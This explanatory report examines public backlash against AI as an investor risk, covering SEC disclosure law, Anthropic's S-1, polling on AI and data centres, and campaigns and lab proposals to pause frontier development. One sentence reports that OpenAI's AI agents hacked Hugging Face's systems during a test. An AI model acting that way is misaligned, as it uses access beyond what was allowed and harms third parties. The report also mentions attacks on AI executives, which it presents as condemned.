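# Public backlash against AI as a business risk: what companies tell investors, and whether popular demands could halt frontier development

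## What is a risk disclosure, and what would count as halting frontier AI?

The backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is public hostility to the technology, expressed in opinion polls, protests, votes, boycotts and opposition to building projects. Some people want lower electricity bills or safer products. Others, including scientists and politicians, want companies to stop building more capable systems, for a while or for good. AI companies now tell their investors that this hostility could damage their business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest warning in the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026. It also said there that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

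Securities law shapes what companies write in a risk disclosure and how much they write, so readers need some knowledge of it to interpret the warning. To judge whether the event a company warns about could happen, they also need a rough idea of what AI developers depend on and what "stopping" them would mean.

### The prospectus and the annual report

Before a company can sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The usual form is Form S-1, and its main part is the prospectus, which investors are supposed to use to decide whether to buy. An outline by the law firm Cooley lists the sections of a prospectus in their typical order: a summary, the risk factors, what the company will do with the money, management's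 account of the finances, a description of the business, executive pay, major shareholders and the financial statements.

The SEC lets a company submit its first drafts of the S-1 confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done this, without giving a price or a number of shares. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page by the software vendor AllMind, the company must publish the S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where managers pitch the shares to large investors.

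Once a company is listed, it must file a public annual report on Form 10-K, which the SEC's investor education office explains in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. The report covers topics in a fixed order, with risk factors near the front as Item 1A. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that it is accurate. SEC staff review these reports and sometimes send comments, but the SEC does not vouch for their contents. Companies update the risk factors in shorter quarterly reports when something material has changed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has filed such reports for years, so its warnings about AI appear in a different kind of document from Anthropic's, under somewhat different rules.

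### What the rules ask for

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, governs risk disclosures. FindLaw's *Risk factors* reproduces the text. A company must discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky", in plain English, under headings, and explain concisely how each one affects the company or the shares. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under "General Risk Factors". If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages at the front.

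Item 105 does not require companies to estimate the probability of each risk or to rank the risks, although companies generally put the more important ones first, according to the SEC's investor guide. The guide adds that the section usually describes the risks but not what the company is doing about them.

What companies must disclose depends mostly on the word "material". Until 2020, the rule required them to disclose the "most significant" risk factors. The SEC changed the wording that year, hoping for shorter and more specific disclosures. In its release, available on govinfo, the SEC uses the Supreme Court's definition of "material". A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable investor deciding how to vote or whether to invest. For an omitted fact, the Court asks whether a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering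 the "total mix" of available information. The justices also feared that too low a bar would lead managers to bury shareholders in trivia.

Unlikely events can pass this test. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about merger talks that might not have led to a deal, the Supreme Court weighed the probability of an event against its size. Courts do not calculate this with figures, but as an illustration, a one-in-fifty chance of wiping out a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion, which most shareholders would want to know about. A company can therefore describe a government ban on its main activity as a material risk even if it privately thinks a ban is improbable.

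### Duty and self-protection

Companies write risk factors because they must. They write very long ones because they can be sued.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, printed in govinfo's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, applies when a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one that it needed to include. Anyone who acquired the shares without knowing of the flaw may sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors, the banks that underwrote the offering, and the accountants and other experts for the parts they certified. Directors and banks, but not the company, can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said. Buyers usually do not have to show that they relied on the document, and where the statute does require reliance, they need not have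 read it.

Damages are based on the fall in the share price. Someone who paid $100 at the offering and sold at $60 before suing could claim $40 a share, minus any part of the fall that the defendants can show had other causes. Buyers must sue within one year of discovering the problem and within three years of the offering. A separate provision lets someone who bought shares through a misleading prospectus return them to the seller and recover the price.

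If an AI developer went public without mentioning organised opposition to its work, and a legislature banned large training runs a year later, shareholders would argue that the company had left out a material fact. Including a paragraph on the subject would have had almost no downside. That imbalance is the main reason risk sections grow. When the SEC asked why the sections were so long, respondents blamed the fear of lawsuits over omitted risks. The SEC's 2020 release cites a study by Anne Beatty and colleagues in which risk-factor sections grew by more than half between 2006 and 2014, while other parts of the annual report grew by about a tenth.

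A risk warning must be accurate. Lawyers caution newly listed companies against describing a risk as hypothetical once it has materialised, because saying that something "could" happen is misleading if it already has. A company that faces protests today is therefore safer disclosing them.

The law treats predictions differently depending on whether the company is already public. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts and business plans. According to govinfo's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable for a forecast that goes wrong if it identified the statement as a forecast and included "meaningful cautionary statements" with it. The company is also not liable if the forecast was immaterial, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the responsible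 executives actually knew it was false. The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO, though the SEC could change that exclusion by rule.

This leaves a company in Anthropic's position with an older, court-made defence called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast is not misleading if it came with specific warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's compliance guide, notes that the defence is open to both public and private companies, that its standard varies between federal appeals courts, and that it is an important fallback where the statutory protection does not apply. Because the defence depends on the quality of the warnings, drafters have good reason to be thorough.

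Companies going public have just as much reason to keep forecasts out. Rose (2022), in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, argues that excluding IPOs from the safe harbor prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections at the time of an IPO, which harms investors. A reader of an IPO prospectus therefore gets a long account of what might go wrong and almost nothing on how likely management thinks any of it is.

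Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing U.S. Capital Markets*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled early in 2026 that when the commission extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried managers most. Instead, they got "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". The 2020 summary rule did not help much, since many companies kept the long version and put a summary on top.

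Atkins then asked whether risk factors serve to inform investors or to build a legal defence, and offered a remedy for each case. If they exist to inform, someone could publish a standard list of risks common to most companies, and each filing could refer to it. If they exist for defence, the SEC could rule that leaving out well-publicised events likely to affect most companies is not a material omission. Cooley's *Risk Factors*, a guide for people drafting an S-1, says the section gives investors a comprehensive understanding of the risks. The same paragraphs plainly serve both purposes, and accounting researchers have tested how much information they still provide. The disclosure rules may loosen, as Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026) reports that the SEC is preparing recommendations to change how companies go public.

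### What frontier development runs on

Frontier development means the research and training that produce AI models more capable than any before them. A model acquires its abilities during training, when specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data over weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers. Few companies can afford training at the largest scale. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in the lead in June, ahead of OpenAI and xAI (owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). It also reported that Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large models, outside the reach of most American law.

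The scarcest input is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Developers buy or rent it years ahead, sometimes from each other. Before Anthropic's filing became public, *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on the investment site Augment, collected reports that Anthropic had contracted to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business. Drawing on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

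The chips are housed in data centres, which need land, a very large electricity supply, cooling and usually local permits. This makes data centres the most physical part of the business and the part that neighbours can see. Companies use the same buildings to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and an outsider cannot easily tell how the owner divides the capacity.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But its compute commitments come to about six times the cash it holds. Anthropic can meet them in full only with future revenue or new capital, so both its customers and its investors can influence how far its development goes.

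Developers also depend on a small group of researchers and engineers who have experience with the largest training runs, and rival companies compete for them. Finally, developers need permission to operate. A data centre needs zoning approval, environmental permits and a grid connection, and the developer needs the legal right to sell the finished model. Companies have mostly been free to decide for themselves whether to train a model, but a legislature could take that freedom away.

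### Halt, pause, moratorium and delay

People who discuss stopping AI often use these words interchangeably, although they describe quite different events.

A halt is a stop to training more capable models with no set end, whether by law or for another reason. In 2023, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs. A pause has an end date or a condition for restarting. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A pause is hard to distinguish from a halt when nobody knows how to meet the condition for restarting.

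A moratorium is a legal ban on an activity for a period, and its effect on frontier AI depends on which activity it bans. A moratorium on training could be a statute that forbade any training run above a stated amount of computation for two years. Companies would still be able to build data centres and sell the models they already had. The city council of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a moratorium on data centres in August 2025, barring new ones for a year. AI companies remained free to train any model on machines elsewhere.

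A delay means that development continues but reaches a given capability later than it would have. For example, a developer might lose a zoning vote in one county, find a site in another state and switch on the same number of chips fourteen months behind schedule. Its next model would then arrive late unless it made up the lost computing power in the meantime. Companies could also agree to slow down. Anthropic discusses "pacing the frontier" in its filing, though Mowshowitz reads the passage as a promise to admit outside evaluators and to do the rest only if the whole industry does.

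That last qualification applies to all of these terms. Several competing companies in more than one country develop frontier AI. If one of them stopped and the others carried on, its shareholders would lose money, but the field would at most be delayed.

### From opinion to decision

For the backlash to halt or slow frontier development, people hostile to AI would first have to organise around a specific demand and vote, sue, boycott or resign over it. Someone with power over a developer would then have to act on that demand. That could be a legislature, a court or a zoning board, or customers, employees and investors who withhold something the company needs. Their decision would have to hold for enough developers, and for long enough, to stop or delay the training of more capable models.

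## How hostile is the public to AI, and how has that changed?

About half of American adults are more worried than excited about AI. That share jumped in 2023 and has hardly moved since. But young adults have become much more negative, and most Americans now tell pollsters they would oppose an AI data centre near their home.

Commentators on the backlash often treat several different opinions as one. A person can worry about AI without wanting new laws, or want strict laws without wanting to stop research. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still oppose a nearby data centre because of the noise. A company assessing its risk has to distinguish these opinions, since a zoning board responds to one and Congress to another. It also has to know how much each opinion matters to people when they vote.

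### Worry since 2021

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest round, for which Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

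| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months in which the public could use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A change in the question's wording cannot account for the jump, because respondents in December 2022 already saw the current version. The earlier version, used in 2021, opened by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, and sampling error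 alone could produce differences that small.

Overall concern stayed flat, but it moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Figures for a single age group are less precise than the total, so one year's change means little. But the rise among young adults is large, and other pollsters find it too.

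Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from the pollster's recurring survey with Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Starting in 2025 therefore shows a growing backlash, but the national figure is almost unchanged since 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

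Quinnipiac University (2026) shows a steeper rise in negative views over a shorter period. In March 2026, 55% of adults said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who were previously undecided, and less of it from people who had expected more good than harm.

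Opinion in other countries has not followed the American path. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compiles surveys that the polling company Ipsos ran in 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who think the benefits of AI products outweigh the drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025, though unevenly. The series ends in 2025, and Gallup's American figures were also improving until that year, so opinion in other countries may have worsened since.

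### What people are worried about

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Gallup asked about the next ten years and got 79%. The sharpest rise was in Quinnipiac University's polls, from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

Far fewer people fear for their own job. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in 2025 but less than half the share who expect job losses in general. Workers who expect to be laid off have a stronger reason to act politically than those who expect it to happen to other people.

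Quinnipiac found that 64% expect AI to do more harm than good in education, up ten points from 2025. It also found that 76% said they could trust what AI produces only some of the time or hardly ever, but that share was practically the same the year before, so distrust of the output does not explain why opinion of AI has recently worsened. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, 71% said they think the increased use of AI will make their personal information less secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

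In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% of adults also said that the people and organisations leading AI development do not represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 5% said they do, and most of the rest felt they did not know enough to answer.

All these questions concern effects that people can already see or easily imagine. None mentions human extinction, the fear behind many of the calls for a halt. The response "more concerned than excited" includes both people who worry about jobs and people who worry about extinction.

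### Party, age and use

Democrats have caught up with Republicans, who had been more worried about AI since 2021. In Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), 50% of one party and 51% of the other were more concerned than excited.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to do so. Gottfried and colleagues report that by February 2026 the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The Republicans' return to the White House in between probably explains much of this change. Democrats also became more doubtful that American companies would develop AI responsibly, while Republicans became less doubtful.

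Voters do not clearly prefer either party on AI. Republicans had a small lead on handling the issue in a September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Such a narrow lead makes it harder to predict which party would take up a proposal to restrict frontier development.

The link between hostility to AI and use of it is weaker than one might expect. More than a billion people worldwide use AI. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter use them daily. Three in ten adults said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

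Most young adults use chatbots, but they are also the group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. This counts against the idea that people will warm to AI once they get used to it. It also means that an AI company cannot predict its future sales from opinion polls, since people evidently keep using products whose wider effects they dislike.

### From wanting rules to wanting a pause

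Support for more regulation is broad and fairly steady. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68% said the government had done "too little", the same as in the spring. But 67% of Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so much of the public wants regulation from a government it expects to regulate badly.

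Many people also think AI is moving too fast. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% said so, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% found it too slow and 16% were unsure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The whole difference could come from how each pollster treats people without an opinion, since leaving out those who were unsure raises Pew's figure to 75% (63 out of 84).

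The questions were not about a pause, so these figures do not measure support for one. Someone who finds AI too fast might want companies to stop training more capable models for six months, or might instead want their employer to stop pushing a chatbot on them, or want more safety testing while training continues. The 63% are better understood as the people a campaign for a pause could hope to win over.

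The share of people who say AI does more harm than good depends heavily on how the question is asked. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose that answer, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac asks people to choose between more harm and more good, and 55% said more harm, 34% said more good and 11% gave no answer. If both surveys had asked the same people about the same thing, removing the middle answer would have moved 16 of Gallup's 52 percentage points to "more harm", 25 to "more good" and 11 to no answer.

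The true split is less certain than that, because Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac asks about people's own daily lives. Pew's respondents are less gloomy about themselves than about society. Still, the headline figure rises from under two-fifths to a clear majority, and the comparison gives no reason to think that people in the middle secretly oppose AI. More of them seem to lean towards AI when a pollster makes them choose.

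A question about a pause leaves the pollster still more to decide:

- It can specify six months or no end date. A respondent could easily back the Future of Life Institute's pause and reject Yudkowsky's halt.
- It can apply to American companies only or to every developer in the world. Mentioning that Chinese laboratories might carry on gives people a reason to say no.
- It can cite the scientists who want a pause, or the medicines that one might delay, or neither.
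- It can offer a neutral answer, and Gallup's results suggest that a great many people would take it.

Support would probably be far higher in a poll that described the scientists' warning, named a short period and offered only "support" or "oppose" than in one that described an open-ended ban and allowed people to be unsure. Both polls would accurately record how people answered, but neither would settle whether the public wants to stop frontier development. A politician who relied on the first could see support fall towards the level in the second as soon as opponents started to advertise.

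### Data centres close to home

Opinion is firmer on data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey of 2–18 March 2026, the pollster's first on the subject. It asked whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the United States. The survey found that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour, including 7% who were strongly in favour.

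Gallup has asked a parallel question about nuclear power plants since 2001, and opposition has never gone above 63%. In the same March survey, 53% opposed having a nuclear plant in their area, a smaller share than opposed a data center.

In April, Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed or supported data centres. AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026) reports that the March survey covered 1,000 adults and the April one 2,054. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, population growth or other uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself. Supporters mainly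 mentioned jobs.

Most of this opposition would apply equally to a large factory that used a lot of water, so counting the 71% as opponents of AI would be a mistake. Many of them might drop their objection if the developer paid for its own power supply and used less water, or if it built in the next county. None of those changes would satisfy a campaigner who wants to end frontier development.

Majorities in every party group are opposed, but strong opposition is more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%). It is also more common among women (55%) than men (43%). Total opposition hardly varies with age, income or education. It is somewhat higher in the Midwest and South than in the West, and much higher among people who worry about the environment (78%) than among those who do not (52%). The group that does not worry may be shrinking. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans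 and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) cites a September poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the previous year.

The level of opposition is less certain than Gallup's figure suggests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in a survey that also ended in March, 22 points lower than Gallup. The two organisations used different samples and questions, and nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of more than 3,200 adults, found 65% opposed and close to 20% in support, which leaves roughly 15% who took neither side.

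The trend is clearer, and opposition to data centres is growing. When Annenberg repeated its question to 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July, opposition had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%. Its result on AI regulation did not change over that period, so something specific to data centres was changing people's minds, most likely the projects themselves and the local arguments about them. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) also describes a sharp fall in support since 2025, and puts strong support at 4%. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject.

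### How much AI matters to voters

The figures so far don't measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues, which political scientists call salience. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name an issue themselves. Every month Gallup asks Americans, without offering a list, what they think is "the most important problem facing this country today". In July 2026 it asked 1,200 adults by telephone (Gallup, 2026).

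AI barely appears in the answers to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The nearest category is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of people named in September 2026, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The technology category stayed at or below 1% in every month from January to September, so on this measure public concern about AI has not detectably risen, even as opposition to data centres grew.

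The category does not mention AI, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may well say "unemployment". But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so few people can have expressed a fear of AI that way.

Polls before the November 2026 midterm elections also showed that the economy was a leading concern for voters. In one, 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). In another, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). A third put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, while 72% of respondents to a separate survey opposed an AI data centre in their community (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as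 the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

An issue that ranks low can still hurt politicians if some people will change their vote over it, give money or turn up at meetings. Abortion was also at 1% in Gallup's September list and guns were below that, yet both have decided American elections.

In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, the incumbent would win by 51% to 49%, a margin of 6,000 votes. If 210,000 of the voters dislike AI but all of them choose a candidate on prices and healthcare, their dislike doesn't affect the result. But if most voters are indifferent to AI and slightly more than 3,000 of the incumbent's supporters switch to the challenger because of a data centre, the incumbent loses because of just over 1% of voters. Other politicians will notice, even if the next national poll still shows AI at 1%.

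Worry about AI in general is widespread and shared across the political spectrum, but few people seem to vote on it, so a politician can respond with a speech or a modest law, or safely do nothing. Opposition to data centres is intense enough that Gallup expects it to lead to grassroots activism and legal challenges, and considers it politically risky to support a local project. The burdens fall on neighbours, who know which building they object to and which council will vote on it.

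A training run has no neighbours of this kind. The harm that campaigners fear from it would fall on everyone, at an unknown date, and residents have no local hearing where they could object. For now, the general public has neither a specific demand nor intense feeling about frontier development, so anyone who wants to stop it has to supply both. A wave of layoffs or an accident that people blame on AI, for instance, could change that quickly, because the public is already suspicious and needs little persuading about whom to blame.

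## Who is calling for a halt, and what exactly do they ask for?

Campaigners have asked the public to support specific demands since March 2023, but they have never agreed on a common one. Their proposals range from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. The heads of several leading AI companies now also say that development should slow down, but they propose much milder measures, most of which depend on their rivals or on governments.

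### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

In its letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to impose its six-month pause as a moratorium on training if laboratories did not quickly agree to it. Fortune (2023) put the early signatories at 1,100 technologists and researchers, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. They worried about jobs as well as about systems that might threaten civilisation. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but apart from Musk the leaders of AI companies did not, according to the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

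No laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The Decoder, a technology news site, later judged that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a different text in May 2023. It was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, which Time printed in full. It stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no request for restrictions, so executives could sign it without changing anything at work.

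PauseAI, a network of volunteers, tried to build a movement around a pause. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, PauseAI's core proposal is an international pause on frontier training until someone proves it safe, which could take far longer than six months. Its members lobby politicians and hold protests, but the wiki lists no policy they have changed.

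Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning any system that can match people at most mental work. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them. In September 2025 one protester began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in the same city, and others did so outside Google DeepMind's in London. The London strikers made a demand that a company could meet more easily, asking DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if its main rivals did too. They ended their strike without getting that statement.

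A few people have gone beyond protest. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI. The group said it had broken with him and remained committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack.

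In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed up with a shorter and more drastic statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*). The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control. Lifting it would also require "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

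Russell, who signed again, denied that this was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". According to The Decoder, he called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But no one yet has a test that shows whether a superintelligent system would stay under control, so the requirement would work as a ban until someone devises one. In most industries, such a requirement would not be a moratorium. A drug company, for example, may not sell a drug until trials show that it is safe, but regulators know how to run those trials.

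### Calls from inside the companies

In June 2026 AI companies themselves began to discuss a halt. Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a paper about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own more capable successors. Claude was already writing over 80% of the company's code. The paper argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Semafor).

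Anthropic's conditions for a pause are that several well-funded laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each can verify that the others have stopped. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic reasons that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead and the wider debate that is needed still would not happen. EM360Tech notes that the terms would also have to settle when a pause begins, when it ends and who checks compliance. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

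*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's proposal and a paper OpenAI published in the same fortnight as calls for a global slowdown. In those two weeks, each company also released a new flagship model and filed confidentially to go public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's proposal "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

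The subject became more urgent in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world control the speed of automated AI research. An early count found 546 signatories from Anthropic (nearly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories are anonymous in a copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026,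 *Pacing the Frontier*).

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Mowshowitz points out, this let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Their comments differed widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" and asked what good security measures would be against machines that improve themselves.

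Both companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace development "at some point in the future", and it wanted the US government to lead the work on how.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and posted a statement on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Many headlines left out Hubinger's caveat, reported in State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), that the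 risk from current models is low and the worry is about future models that improve themselves.

Press reports called Coxon's text an open letter, although he was its only signatory. It contained no policy demand, but he urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) complained that he never explained what anyone was supposed to do. Coxon still drew more than 100 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024.

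Lichtenberg thinks people were ready to listen because data centres had made them angry in the meantime. He also warns that public attention isn't evidence that a claim is true. People find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, whether it is true or false, an effect the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, SiliconANGLE reported.

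Days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
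3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The most ambitious agreement he described was a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Altman and Musk supported a slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman promised outside evaluators similar access.

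President Trump rejected the idea. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this to his view of AI as a contest with China. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fear-mongering" (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

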